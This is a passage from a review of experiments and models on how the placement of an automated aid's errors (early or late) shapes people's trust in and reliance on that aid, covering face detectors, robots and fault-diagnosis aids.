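If error placement matters anywhere, it should be on hard cases, where users can't easily tell whether the advice is right. Suppose one user believes an aid is right 60% of the time and another believes 80%, because they met its errors at different points. Their odds that a given piece of advice is right are 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1. Both then notice something about a recommendation that is 50 times as likely when the advice is wrong as when it is right. Dividing the odds by 50 lowers their estimates to 3% and 7%, so both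 reject the advice. If the case is so unclear that looking at it reveals nothing, they stay at 60% and 80% and may act differently.

People can sometimes recognise bad advice on their own. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants gave wrong recommendations much lower trust ratings than correct ones before learning which were wrong. But trust fell over the session in one series of cases and stayed fairly stable in another, a difference the researchers thought might depend partly on where the errors came in each series.

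People who can judge advice still form an opinion of the aid. In Nourani, King and Ragan's insect experiment, the people who could recognise the errors were the ones whose trust depended on the order of the errors. The third view is therefore more plausible as a claim about reliance than about trust.

### A face detector that improved or got worse

Pesenti and colleagues ran the largest test, in a study of explanatory interactive learning, a method of improving AI models. People review a model's explanations of its outputs and correct the bad ones, and developers use the corrections to update the model. If the order of the outputs biased people, their corrections would be less useful.

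Participants saw 40 heavily blurred photographs, each containing one face and a box that an AI model had supposedly placed around it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to where they thought the face was. Correct boxes enclosed the face exactly. Half of the incorrect ones covered a quarter of it, and the rest missed it entirely.

The first experiment had 359 participants. For one group, the model's accuracy rose from 40% on the first 20 images to 80% on the last 20. It stayed at 60% for another group and fell from 80% to 40% for the third. All three groups saw the same images and the same 16 errors.

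Pesenti and colleagues measured agreement as the share of the model's box that the participant's final box covered. Agreement averaged 0.80 when the model's box was correct and 0.18 when it was incorrect. A participant who corrected every error perfectly would still have scored 0.125 on the incorrect boxes, because half of them partly covered the face. The table shows agreement with incorrect boxes and the average final rating of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness.

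| Model's accuracy | Agreement, easy images | Agreement, difficult images | Rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.14 | 0.19 | 3.06 |
| Constant | 0.15 | 0.24 | 3.11 |
| Falling | 0.13 | 0.24 | 3.13 |

On easy images, all three groups scored close to what perfect correction would give. On difficult images, the group that saw most of the errors early agreed with incorrect boxes significantly less than the other two groups. Pesenti and colleagues interpreted this as a small primacy effect, in which early errors made people less willing to accept the model's answer when they were unsure of their own. The groups' ratings were almost identical (p = 0.909), so participants did not seem aware of the effect.

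The effect came mainly from difficult images on which the model's box was partly wrong, and these errors were the hardest to see. In a pilot study with 19 people, participants' final boxes on such images covered 41% of the face on average, compared with 25% for the model's own boxes. On easy images with the same kind of error, participants' boxes covered 83%. This fits the prediction that an aid's history matters when people can learn little from the case itself.

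However, the evidence for primacy is weaker than the p-value (below 0.001) suggests. The rising group saw 12 of the 16 errors in the first half, while the falling group saw 12 in the second half, after a run of mostly correct boxes. The gap could therefore reflect complacency after good performance as easily as lasting distrust after bad performance. Each group also saw the images in a single fixed order, so which images came early or late may have contributed to the gap.

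The task also made a null result more likely. Participants had to decide on every box, so nobody could give up on the model. They could also move the box wherever they liked, and such control may weaken the effect of timing, as in Kim, Yang and Zhang's study.

### Accuracy before and after an update

The second experiment, with 354 participants, was a cleaner test of whether a bad start affects later behaviour. In the first session of 40 images, the model was 40%, 60% or 80% accurate, depending on the group. The second session was identical for all groups, and the model was 60% accurate. The groups differed in the total number of errors (40 in the group with the worst start and 24 in the group with the best) as well as their timing, so any influence of the model's history was more likely to show.

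The first session had little visible effect on the second. Average agreement with the model in the first session was 0.42, 0.57 and 0.70 across the three conditions, largely because people had more correct boxes to agree with when the model was more accurate. In the second session, it was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61, with no significant difference. Ratings of the model were also similar, at 3.38, 3.43 and 3.34 (p = 0.821).

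In the second session, participants' accuracy on images with incorrect boxes was 68% after the worst start and 70% after the best. The difference was statistically significant, but Pesenti and colleagues warned that it might be noise. It also does not fit the idea of lasting distrust, since people who had seen the worst model were slightly worse at correcting its later errors. They may have relied on it more because it seemed to have improved.

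Between the sessions, participants waited five seconds while the researchers supposedly updated the model with feedback from all users. Pesenti and colleagues suggested that people may reset their expectations after an update. That would be sensible, because an old version's record is weak evidence about a new one. If people did reset their expectations, the experiment shows only that they set aside a history they have reason to think is out of date. Running the same two sessions without announcing an update would test whether they also set aside a history when they have no such reason.

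In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) told some of their 107 participants, but not others, that a face detector would update between rounds. The announcement made no significant difference to trust or perceived accuracy. However, the detector was 80% accurate in every round, so participants had no poor early performance to discount.

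### Noticing a change without losing trust

In an earlier study with a similar detector, *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, the same group (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs. The detector made 18 errors in every condition, but its accuracy across the rounds either rose from 70% to 80% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 80% to 70%. Some participants corrected the detector's boxes, while others only said whether it was right on each image.

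Participants noticed the changes. Those with the improving detector reported more positive change than those with the worsening one, by almost two standard deviations. Yet the direction of change had no significant effect on how strongly they agreed, at the end, with three statements about trust, such as "The system performs reliably". Correcting the boxes did lower trust, perhaps because the extra work made the errors more memorable.

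The errors were easy to see, and Honeycutt and colleagues excluded only four of 157 participants for accurately judging fewer than 75% of the errors or fewer than 75% of the correct images. Participants could therefore keep a fairly accurate count of the errors, and a count that gave every trial equal weight would have been the same in every condition. The averages would also match if some people gave more weight to the first round and others to the last. Pesenti and colleagues blurred their photographs partly because they thought such obvious errors left little room for order effects.

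The errors were also only mildly concentrated. The improving detector made nine, six and three errors in the three rounds, and the worsening one made three, six and nine, a much weaker contrast than Sanchez's 30 perfect minutes followed by a run of failures. The experiment did not measure reliance, so it cannot show whether people who noticed the detector getting worse would have started to ignore it.

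After this result, Honeycutt and colleagues kept accuracy constant in their later experiments, but people's estimates of it still changed. Estimates for the face detector fell between the first and third rounds, while estimates for a program that classified textbook passages rose, although both systems were 80% accurate throughout. The rise appeared again when the researchers counterbalanced the order of the three sets of passages, so one particular order did not cause it. Researchers who only compare ratings from early and late in a session could mistake this drift for an effect of error placement.

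### Flat trust and changing reliance

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) found that a questionnaire can miss changes in behaviour. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49, both before and after seeing an aid's recommendation. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, so it made 75 errors in each. Each group had 40 people after exclusions, and participants rated their trust every ten trials.

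Trust did not differ significantly between the groups or change significantly over the session, even though the aid went from perfect to no better than chance, or the reverse. The switch rate, however, followed reliability, rising by about two percentage points per block in the group whose aid improved and falling by about three in the group whose aid worsened. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was (p < 0.001).

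Participants received no outcome feedback, so it is not obvious how they kept track of the aid's reliability. They may have switched to its answers more often when it was more reliable without keeping track. Suppose that someone's first answers are right 75% of the time. When the aid disagrees, they switch 40% of the time if their first answer was right and 60% if it was wrong, because they feel less sure of their wrong answers. With a 50% reliable aid, their first answer is right in three-quarters of disagreements, so their switch rate is 45%. With a perfect aid, their first answer is wrong in every disagreement, so the rate is 60%. The rate rises by 15 points even though they remember nothing about the aid and treat its advice the same way.

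If that is what happened, the changing switch rate supports the view that people judge advice case by case. Holland and colleagues instead favoured the explanation that participants could not assess their own performance and relied on the aid whether their first answers were right or wrong. Separate switch rates for correct and wrong advice would help to settle this, but their measure combined the two. They found no significant effect of error placement on the overall switch rate (p = 0.78).

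The trust ratings are less consistent across similar experiments. Holland and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust fell whether the aid was improving or getting worse. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) repeated the colour task with another 80 people and showed them the correct answer after every trial. The group whose aid started out perfect trusted it more throughout, even though that aid ended at 50% accuracy and the other group's at 100%.

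This gap in trust between the groups is evidence against the view that placement matters little, from an experiment in which everyone could tell when the aid was wrong. But the reported statistic, F(1, 452) = 28.1, appears to treat several ratings from each person as coming from different people. If each person's ratings hardly varied across the six blocks, the correct value would be about a sixth as large and only just significant. The researchers also took no trust rating before the aid's first recommendations, so a gap that stays the same from start to finish could mean either that first impressions lasted or that one group happened to contain more trusting people.

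Trust and the assessment of individual answers can also differ in the other direction, as people can evidently recognise good answers from a model they still distrust. PNNL (2025), a US national laboratory, reported a study in which people rated a language model's trivia answers. After an error, trust in the model recovered much more slowly than ratings of the answers' reliability, and some participants described lasting distrust even though the later answers were accurate.

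### A bad forecast in the first round

*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) reports a forecasting experiment that found no "algorithm aversion" after an error. Participants predicted river levels to decide how high to stack sandbags, and lost money for every centimetre they were off. They made each forecast before seeing an adviser's forecast, could revise it afterwards, and then learned the actual level. The adviser's first forecast was badly wrong and the next nine were good. The researchers told some participants that the adviser was an algorithm and others that it was a human expert. The analysis covered 87 people.

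Between the first and second rounds, weight of advice changed by about the same amount for the algorithm and the expert (estimated difference 0.007). By the tenth round, reliance on the algorithm had risen by 0.28 more than reliance on the expert, or by 0.32 after adjusting for participants' initial expectations. Only the adjusted figure was significant at the 5% level.

These results provide little evidence about placement because the bad forecast came first for everyone, so there was no late error to compare it with. "No aversion" here means that people did not turn away from the algorithm more than from the expert, and they could have turned away from both. That comparison is also imprecise. The standard error was 0.137, so the true difference could plausibly have been as large as 0.27 in either direction, which is large relative to the average weight of advice of 0.36.

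The display may have softened the effect of the early error, because each forecast came with the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods. Someone who sees that figure has less reason to judge an adviser by one bad round. Most experiments on placement give people no such record, so they have to judge the adviser from the scripted trials alone.

### How large an effect the studies could have missed

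A non-significant result is informative only if the study would probably have detected an effect large enough to matter. With two groups of *n* people, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations. That is 0.36 for Pesenti and colleagues (about 119 people per group), 0.55 for the 2020 face detector study (about 51) and 0.63 for Holland and colleagues (40).

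In Sanchez's experiment, placement changed trust by well over one standard deviation, and all three studies would very probably have detected an effect that large. Freel and colleagues found a gap of only about 0.4 standard deviations between a severe error on the first image and one on the last, and the two smaller studies would probably have missed an effect of that size.

Pesenti and colleagues' results are precise enough to be evidence that the effect is small. In their second experiment, the groups with the worst and best starts differed in later agreement by 0.02, and the spread of the scores makes a true difference above 0.05 unlikely. The same groups had differed by 0.28 while the model was more accurate for one than the other. For people who must inspect every output and have just heard about an update, a bad first session seems to make very little difference to later agreement.

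## Why studies of early and late errors disagree

The experiments that did find an effect of error placement disagree about its direction, largely because of what they measured and when. A trust rating at the end of a session comes straight after a late error but many correct trials after an early one. Early errors have more influence on average reliance over the session, because more trials follow them. The same people could therefore seem to react more to late errors in their final ratings and more to early errors in their average reliance.

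### How one rule produces both findings

Suppose that a user's trust in an aid, *T*, is their estimate of the chance that it is right. After each trial, trust moves a fifth of the way toward the latest result:

new *T* = *T* + 0.2(*x* − *T*)

Here *x* is 1 if the advice was correct and 0 if it was wrong. (The earlier example of recency used a slower version of this rule, which moved trust a tenth of the way.) The user starts with trust of 0.8 and completes ten trials, and the advice is wrong on three of them. The table shows trust after each trial.

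| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors first | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Errors last | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Trust ends at 0.88 when the errors come first and at 0.49 when they come last, so a researcher who asked for a single rating at the end would conclude that late errors do far more damage. But people decide whether to follow advice before they learn whether it is right, so their reliance depends on their trust before each trial. That trust averages 0.66 over the session when the errors come first and 0.85 when they come last, which makes early errors look worse.

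The contrast is just as strong if reliance is all or nothing. A user who follows the aid only when trust is at least 0.65 follows it on five of the ten trials when the errors come first and on nine when they come last. Overreliance also differs, although the user applies the same rule throughout. They follow one of the three wrong recommendations when the errors come first and two when they come last.

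Several of the conflicting results fit this pattern. The results from Sanchez and from Freel and colleagues, which suggest that late errors matter more, came from ratings taken after the final trial. The advantage of a good start in Nourani, King and Ragan's experiment came partly from ratings averaged over the session.

### Counting, and what true primacy would look like

A user who keeps an exact count of the aid's successes and failures ends with the same trust whether the errors come early or late. Statisticians describe such a user's beliefs with a Beta distribution, which uses the two counts to spread probability over the possible values of the aid's accuracy. If the user starts, as before, with four successes and one failure (an estimate of 0.8), seven correct recommendations and three errors bring the counts to 11 and 4 and the estimate to 11/15, or about 0.73.

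Yet this user's average trust before each trial is still much lower when the errors come first, at 0.64 compared with 0.86. Lower average trust or reliance after early errors is therefore not evidence that people give early errors special weight.

True primacy, where early results still count for more once everyone has seen the same record, would arise if people became much less responsive to new results as they gained experience. The learning rate is the share of the gap that trust moves on each trial, which is 0.2 in the first rule. The counting user's learning rate falls from 1/6 on the first trial to 1/15 on the tenth, because each new result is a smaller part of a growing record. That decline gives every trial equal weight, so primacy requires a rate that falls faster.

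Suppose the learning rate starts at 0.2 and shrinks by a fifth after every trial, so that it is below 0.03 by the tenth. Early errors then leave final trust lower than late errors do.

| Updating rule | Final trust, errors first | Final trust, errors last | Average trust, errors first | Average trust, errors last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Counting | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
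| Steeply falling learning rate | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

Recency, even weighting and primacy can be distinguished by the final values but hardly by the averages, which are nearly the same under all three rules.

The speed of recovery also depends on the learning rate. If the rate is constant, people recover equally fast from early and late errors. If it falls steeply, an early drop in reliance lasts because the user has almost stopped learning by the time the good advice arrives. Kim, Yang and Zhang found a lasting drop in reliance after an early error, which fits a steeply falling rate. But they also found that the drop after a late error was temporary, and a steeply falling rate would make that drop small and slow to fade. This mismatch favours the other explanation, that people stopped paying attention to the algorithm after an early failure.

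### What trial-by-trial ratings show

To find out which rule people follow, researchers need to measure how much each result changes people's trust. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, collected such data from 75 people at the University of Michigan. Participants looked at 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they had to pick the picture they had seen from a pair. In each trial, they went through the usual sequence of answer, advice and revision, and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust on a slider, which the researchers converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The aid was 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, depending on the group.

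Depending on what the participant had done, correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points. Trust fell by 5.0 points when people gave up a right answer for the aid's wrong one, but by only 3.7 when they kept their right answer. Late errors could therefore reduce trust more than early ones, because people are more likely to follow a wrong recommendation after a long run of correct advice.

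Yang and colleagues concluded, as earlier studies had, that errors affect trust more than successes do. This difference alone does not make the placement of errors matter. If every error lowered trust by four points and every success raised it by 1.5, final trust would be the same in any order, unless trust hit the top or bottom of the scale. Order affects final trust only if the size of each change depends on the current level of trust or on how much the user has already seen.

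Much of the imbalance between losses and gains in trust could arise because trust was already high. Averaged over the three groups, it was about 70 out of 100 after the last trial, so it could fall by 70 points but rise by only 30. If a user's trust always moved the same fraction of the way toward 0 after an error and toward 100 after a success, an error at that level would lower it 2.3 times as much as a success would raise it. In the two comparisons where only the correctness of the advice differed, the losses were 2.6 and 3.1 times the gains. Errors probably carried some additional weight, since both ratios are above 2.3 and final trust was below the aid's accuracy in every group (57, 74 and 82 for aids that were 70%, 80% and 90% accurate).

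These figures imply a learning rate of about 0.05, a quarter of the one in the example. At that rate, the ten-trial user would finish at 0.78 with errors first and 0.74 with errors last. Final ratings in the experiment had standard deviations of 15 to 26 points, so a four-point gap would be about 0.2 standard deviations, too small for most of the studies that found no effect of order to detect. The gap would be much wider over a longer session. With the same error rate over 40 trials, or 12 errors, the user would finish at 0.86 if the errors all came first and 0.51 if they all came last. A short experiment and a long one could therefore give different results even if their participants updated their trust in the same way.

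Yang and colleagues did not vary error placement, so their data are not a direct test of these predictions. They describe a model by Guo and Yang that treats trust as a Beta distribution. The model reflects three regularities: trust depends on its previous level, changes more after errors than after successes, and settles as people keep using the same automation. According to Yang and colleagues, the model predicts trust more accurately than earlier models.

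A counting rule can reproduce all three regularities without any effect of error placement on final trust. When each error adds three to the count of failures instead of one, the user who started with four successes and one failure finishes with trust of 11/21, or 0.52, whether the errors came first or last. If late errors do lower final trust more than early ones, a model of this kind needs some way to give old results less weight. A good fit to sessions with scattered errors does not show that the model can omit this.

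*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) gives some evidence about whether people become less responsive. In the study, 54 people worked with a robot that failed repeatedly, and the researchers modelled their trust ratings after each failure. Trust depended on the failure's severity and the participant's prior trust, but not on whether the failure came early or late in the sequence (p = 0.90). A steeply falling learning rate should have made later failures less damaging, although a short series of failures would give the rate little time to fall.

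The severity of the previous failure also mattered, even after the analysis controlled for trust just before the current failure. People evidently carried over something that their last rating did not capture. All three updating rules leave this out, because they keep nothing from past trials except the current estimate and, at most, the number of trials so far.

### Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model

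Psychologists had already found both primacy and recency in studies of how people combine evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) was an attempt to explain when each appears. In their account, people start from their current belief and adjust it as evidence arrives. If *S* is the strength of a belief between 0 and 1, and *s* is the strength of a new piece of evidence, the adjustments are:

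evidence against: new *S* = *S* − *αsS*

evidence in favour: new *S* = *S* + *βs*(1 − *S*)

The constants *α* and *β* represent a person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. If both are 0.2 and each result has a strength of 1, these equations are the same as the constant-rate rule for trust.

The model therefore has what Hogarth and Einhorn called a contrast effect. As Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, the same piece of unfavourable evidence lowers a stronger belief more. In the ten-trial example, the first error lowers trust by 16 points on trial 1, when trust is 0.80, and by 19 points on trial 8, when trust is 0.96. As a result, according to Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, mixed evidence should produce strong recency, while evidence that is all favourable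 or all unfavourable should produce no order effect. Any session with both correct advice and errors provides mixed evidence.

Experiments on other kinds of judgement support the prediction of recency. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency with mixed evidence, even after training intended to help participants understand the task. The effect was larger when the favourable and unfavourable items were further apart in value. If the same holds for trust in an aid, the timing of severe errors should matter more than that of mild ones, as it does in Freel and colleagues' averages.

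Practice does not seem to remove order effects either. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants classified planes as hostile or commercial from their route and identification, and received feedback over a series of trials. The order of these two clues still influenced their beliefs, mostly as Hogarth and Einhorn had predicted. However, the study tested the order of clues about a single plane, while error placement concerns the order of many separate cases.

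Hogarth and Einhorn also thought that the order effect depends on when people give their judgement. If people answer after every item, each answer becomes the starting point for the next adjustment, which favours recency. If they answer only once, after a short and simple series, they may form a view from the first items and then adjust it once for all the rest, which favours primacy. In two experiments reported in *Number averaging behavior* (1970), participants saw a series of numbers and guessed the average only at the end, and the earlier numbers influenced their guesses more. For complex evidence, Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency whether people answered after every item or only at the end. For long series, they expected a shift toward primacy as people became less sensitive to new items.

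The timing of the question does not seem to be the main reason reliance studies disagree. If it were, single ratings at the end should tend to produce primacy and repeated ratings recency, but the results are closer to the reverse. The single ratings in Sanchez's and Freel and colleagues' experiments suggested that late errors mattered more, while the signs of primacy came from experiments with repeated ratings, by Nourani, King and Ragan and by Holland and Neyedli. In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, the performance of the group that began with a perfect aid also followed the aid's changing reliability more closely, which suggests that this group kept relying on the aid more than other participants did as it got worse.

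One reason may be that people who use an aid have to judge it repeatedly, whether or not anyone asks for a rating. Sanchez's participants had to keep deciding whether to check for deer, while someone guessing the average of a list of numbers makes no such decisions before the end. The complexity and length of the series do not consistently explain the results either, since Sanchez's hour-long session was one of the longest and still produced low trust after late errors. The belief-adjustment model is therefore more useful for showing how recency could arise than for predicting which experiments will find it.

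Asking for ratings may change how people form their opinions. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), participants watched a robot make four grasps in each trial and could move a trust slider at any time. They usually waited until the last grasp, apparently because they wanted more evidence first. If people naturally judge results in batches, asking for a rating after every result could lead them to update their opinions step by step, which produces recency effects.

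### Moving a robot's failures and rating trust during the run

The robot experiments by Desai's group, mentioned earlier, are direct evidence that the timing of the measurement matters. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), participants guided a robot through a slalom course while doing a second task. They could let the robot steer itself or switch to a mode in which they shared control. The robot's self-steering became unreliable for part of some runs. The researchers varied when this happened and counterbalanced the order of the runs.

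*The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, reports that trust, which participants rated in a questionnaire after each run, fell most when the unreliable period came in the middle or at the end.

In later experiments, the researchers asked participants to press buttons during the run to report rises and falls in their trust. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) found that the questionnaire after the run "masked" the trust lost to early drops in reliability. If trust had recovered by the end of the run, the questionnaire would correctly record high trust at that point, but it would be a poor guide to how willing people had been to use the robot earlier in the run.

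The constant-rate rule would produce both of Desai's results, but the real-time ratings also showed inertia, meaning that trust responded slowly when the robot's reliability changed. Lee and Moray saw something similar in 1992 with a simulated pasteurisation plant. According to Lewis and colleagues, when faults continued from trial to trial, trust took six trials to reach its lowest point and then began to recover despite the continuing faults. Under all three updating rules, trust cannot rise during an unbroken series of errors. The participants may have learned to work around the faults, which would make the plant less risky to use but no more reliable.

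Because of inertia, trust may take several trials to reach its lowest point after an error. If it does, a rating taken immediately after a late error, as in Freel and colleagues' last-image condition, will miss part of the loss.

Small events can also change trust between one rating and the next. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust in a robot delivering construction materials averaged 65.3 at the start. It rose to 76.5 after the robot succeeded and showed a happy face, then fell to 57.0 after a scripted failure. After the robot showed a sad face and apologised, trust returned to 65.6, although the robot had done no further work. A researcher who measured trust only at the start and after the apology would have found almost no change.

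The slalom experiment also recorded behaviour, which is harder to interpret. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalysed the runs in which reliability dropped. Participants switched between self-steering and shared control 125 times in runs with an early drop, 181 times in runs with a drop in the middle and 94 times in the remaining condition. These totals cover the whole run, so an early drop had more time to cause switches than a late one. They also combine switches toward the robot's control with switches away from it.

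The evidence on how quickly people reacted is inconsistent. Across all switches, participants took twice as long to stop using self-steering after a drop in the middle as after an early one. But when Kaniarasu and colleagues considered only switches that followed a warning about a wrong turn, reactions were slowest in the early-drop runs. They concluded that people take longer to recognise a drop near the start, perhaps because they do not yet know how the robot normally performs. This conclusion is based on only 39 of the 400 switches.

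The 2012 study also found that participants' trust was more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. People who struggled with the course might have trusted the robot less whatever it did, and an early drop in reliability gave them more to cope with while they were still learning. Anyone modeling trust only from the aid's successes and failures would attribute the resulting loss of trust entirely to the robot.

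### A design that would separate the explanations

An experiment could distinguish between the updating rules if participants rated their trust after every trial and researchers compared the conditions after the same number of correct recommendations since the last error. Suppose that everyone completes 20 trials and the aid makes three consecutive errors, on trials 1 to 3 in the early condition and trials 11 to 13 in the late one. Researchers can then compare trust seven trials after the last error, which is trial 10 in the early condition and trial 20 in the late one. They can also compare both groups at trial 20, when everyone has seen 17 correct recommendations and three errors. The table shows what each rule predicts if trust starts at 0.8.

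| Updating rule | Early errors, trial 10 | Early errors, trial 20 | Late errors, trial 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Counting | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Steeply falling learning rate | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

If people update at a constant rate, both groups should trust the aid about equally seven trials after their last error. Lower trust in the early group at that point would rule out a constant rate, but it could mean either counting or primacy, because the late group has seen ten more correct recommendations. Comparing the groups at trial 20 distinguishes the two, because someone who counts would trust the aid equally in both conditions, whereas a steeply falling learning rate would leave trust lower after early errors.

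A third group that saw no errors would show how trust changes with practice or fatigue. The researchers should also ask some participants to rate the aid only at the end, in case frequent ratings lead people to give more weight to recent trials. Recording the switch rate alongside trust would show whether reliance recovers at the same pace as trust, though participants' first answers would have to differ from the advice on enough of the trials after the errors.

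The main difficulty is sample size. The table uses a learning rate of 0.2 for the constant rule. At 0.05, the rate Yang and colleagues' data suggest, the gap at trial 20 would shrink from nine points to four. Detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations with 80% probability takes roughly 390 people per group. Subtracting each person's trust rating before the first trial from their later ratings would reduce that number if ratings are stable within people. A longer block of errors would also help, as long as the aid made the same number of errors in both conditions.

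## The first error after a run of correct advice

Users of a reliable aid have usually seen a lot of correct advice before it makes its first mistake. Researchers can reproduce this in an experiment by making the aid correct on every trial until a critical one, where it gives a wrong recommendation. Every participant then sees the error after the same run of correct advice.

Experiments that place the first error after a run of correct advice raise two separate questions. One is whether the run makes people more likely to miss the error. The other is whether reliance falls more after this error than after later ones. An experiment that ends on the trial with the error can show how many people followed the wrong advice, but not what they did next. If the run makes the first error easy to miss, reliance could stay as high as before.

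### The first-failure effect

*Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention* (Wickens and Xu, 2002) reviewed experiments on imperfect automation and considered the harm done by an aid's first failure separately from that done by later ones. According to Sanchez, Wickens and Xu argued that trust and reliance can drop more sharply after the first failure because people have come to expect success. They also thought that this effect depends largely on the instructions people receive beforehand. Presumably, a first error surprises people more if they expected a perfect aid than if they knew it might fail.

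The drop can be larger after the first error even if people don't treat that error as special. For the user from earlier sections who keeps an exact tally, an error after 20 correct recommendations lowered the estimate of the aid's accuracy by about four percentage points. A second error after another 20 correct ones would lower it by only two.

The run of correct advice before an error may also matter more than whether the error is the first. Sanchez reports that in Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, a failure significantly lowered trust when it followed a period of reliable operation but had little effect when it followed other failures. If the preceding run does matter more, an aid's fifth error could lower trust as much as its first if enough correct advice came just before it. A fair test would compare first and later errors that follow equally long runs.

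The early evidence did not meet this standard. Sanchez cited a 2002 study by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu as evidence against the first-failure effect and Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) as evidence for it. In the 1996 experiment, some participants had to track a target, manage fuel and monitor the engines at once in a flight simulator. They were worse at detecting a single failure of the automation than at detecting engine malfunctions under manual control. More of them noticed the failure in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last ten.

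These results concern whether people noticed the error. The experiment included only one failure, so it could not compare the drop in reliance after a first error with the drop after a later one. It is also unclear whether the aid's good record caused people to miss the late failure. Detection declined in the same way among people doing a simple visual vigilance task, so the people using the aid may have missed the failure because their attention faded. Molloy and Parasuraman found no decline among people who only monitored the engines.

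A steady record may lead people to miss errors mainly when they have other tasks to attend to. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people who had other tasks besides monitoring missed far more failures after about 20 minutes if the automation's reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well in both conditions.

### An aid that failed after 18 correct diagnoses

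In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) staged a first failure during a task with several competing demands. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, such as a valve leaking or sticking open, they had to identify it and send the right repair order. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

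Three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed each fault. They could check its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which stayed visible for ten seconds at a time. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to verify. The researchers had trained everyone to find faults without help, and they warned the aided groups that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and got one wrong.

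Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. The proportion did not differ significantly between an aid that only gave a diagnosis (43%), one that also recommended actions (50%) and one that carried out the repair once the participant approved it (36%). In a fourth group, which worked without an aid throughout, 13 of 14 people identified the same fault correctly, so many of those who followed the aid would probably have avoided the mistake without it.

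This comparison shows how much harm the wrong diagnosis did, but not whether the 18 correct diagnoses before it contributed to that harm, because every group that received the wrong diagnosis received the correct ones first.

Skipped checks explain only some of the errors. As the session went on, participants looked at fewer of the useful but non-essential readings, but they kept looking at about 94% of the essential ones, with no significant decline. Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to recognize that it was wrong.

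Manzey and colleagues suspected that these people had looked at the readings without taking them in. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas those who caught the error slowed down. This fits the suspicion, but the people who caught the error may have slowed down because they had already noticed the contradiction.

### Five or 20 correct diagnoses

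The next experiment varied both the length of the run and whether the error was the aid's first. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) first reported it in *Misuse of automation*, and the 2012 article gave more detail. The 88 participants, in four groups of 22, all used the aid that carried out repairs itself. In one group, the aid gave five correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. In another, it gave 20 before the wrong one. The other two groups had the same sequences, except that the aid also got the first fault wrong. The researchers told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, so nobody could tell when the session was about to end.

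The table shows how many people followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

| Earlier wrong diagnosis? | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |

Overall, 20% of people followed the final error when it was the aid's first error, compared with 5% when it was the second. Manzey and colleagues reported this difference as significant (p < 0.03). But only 11 people in total followed the error, and an exact test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.05.

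The length of the run made no significant difference. Among people who had seen no earlier error, twice as many followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones as after 20, whereas growing complacency would have had the opposite effect. The groups were small, but by a rough calculation the longer run is unlikely to have raised the proportion who followed the wrong diagnosis by more than about ten percentage points.

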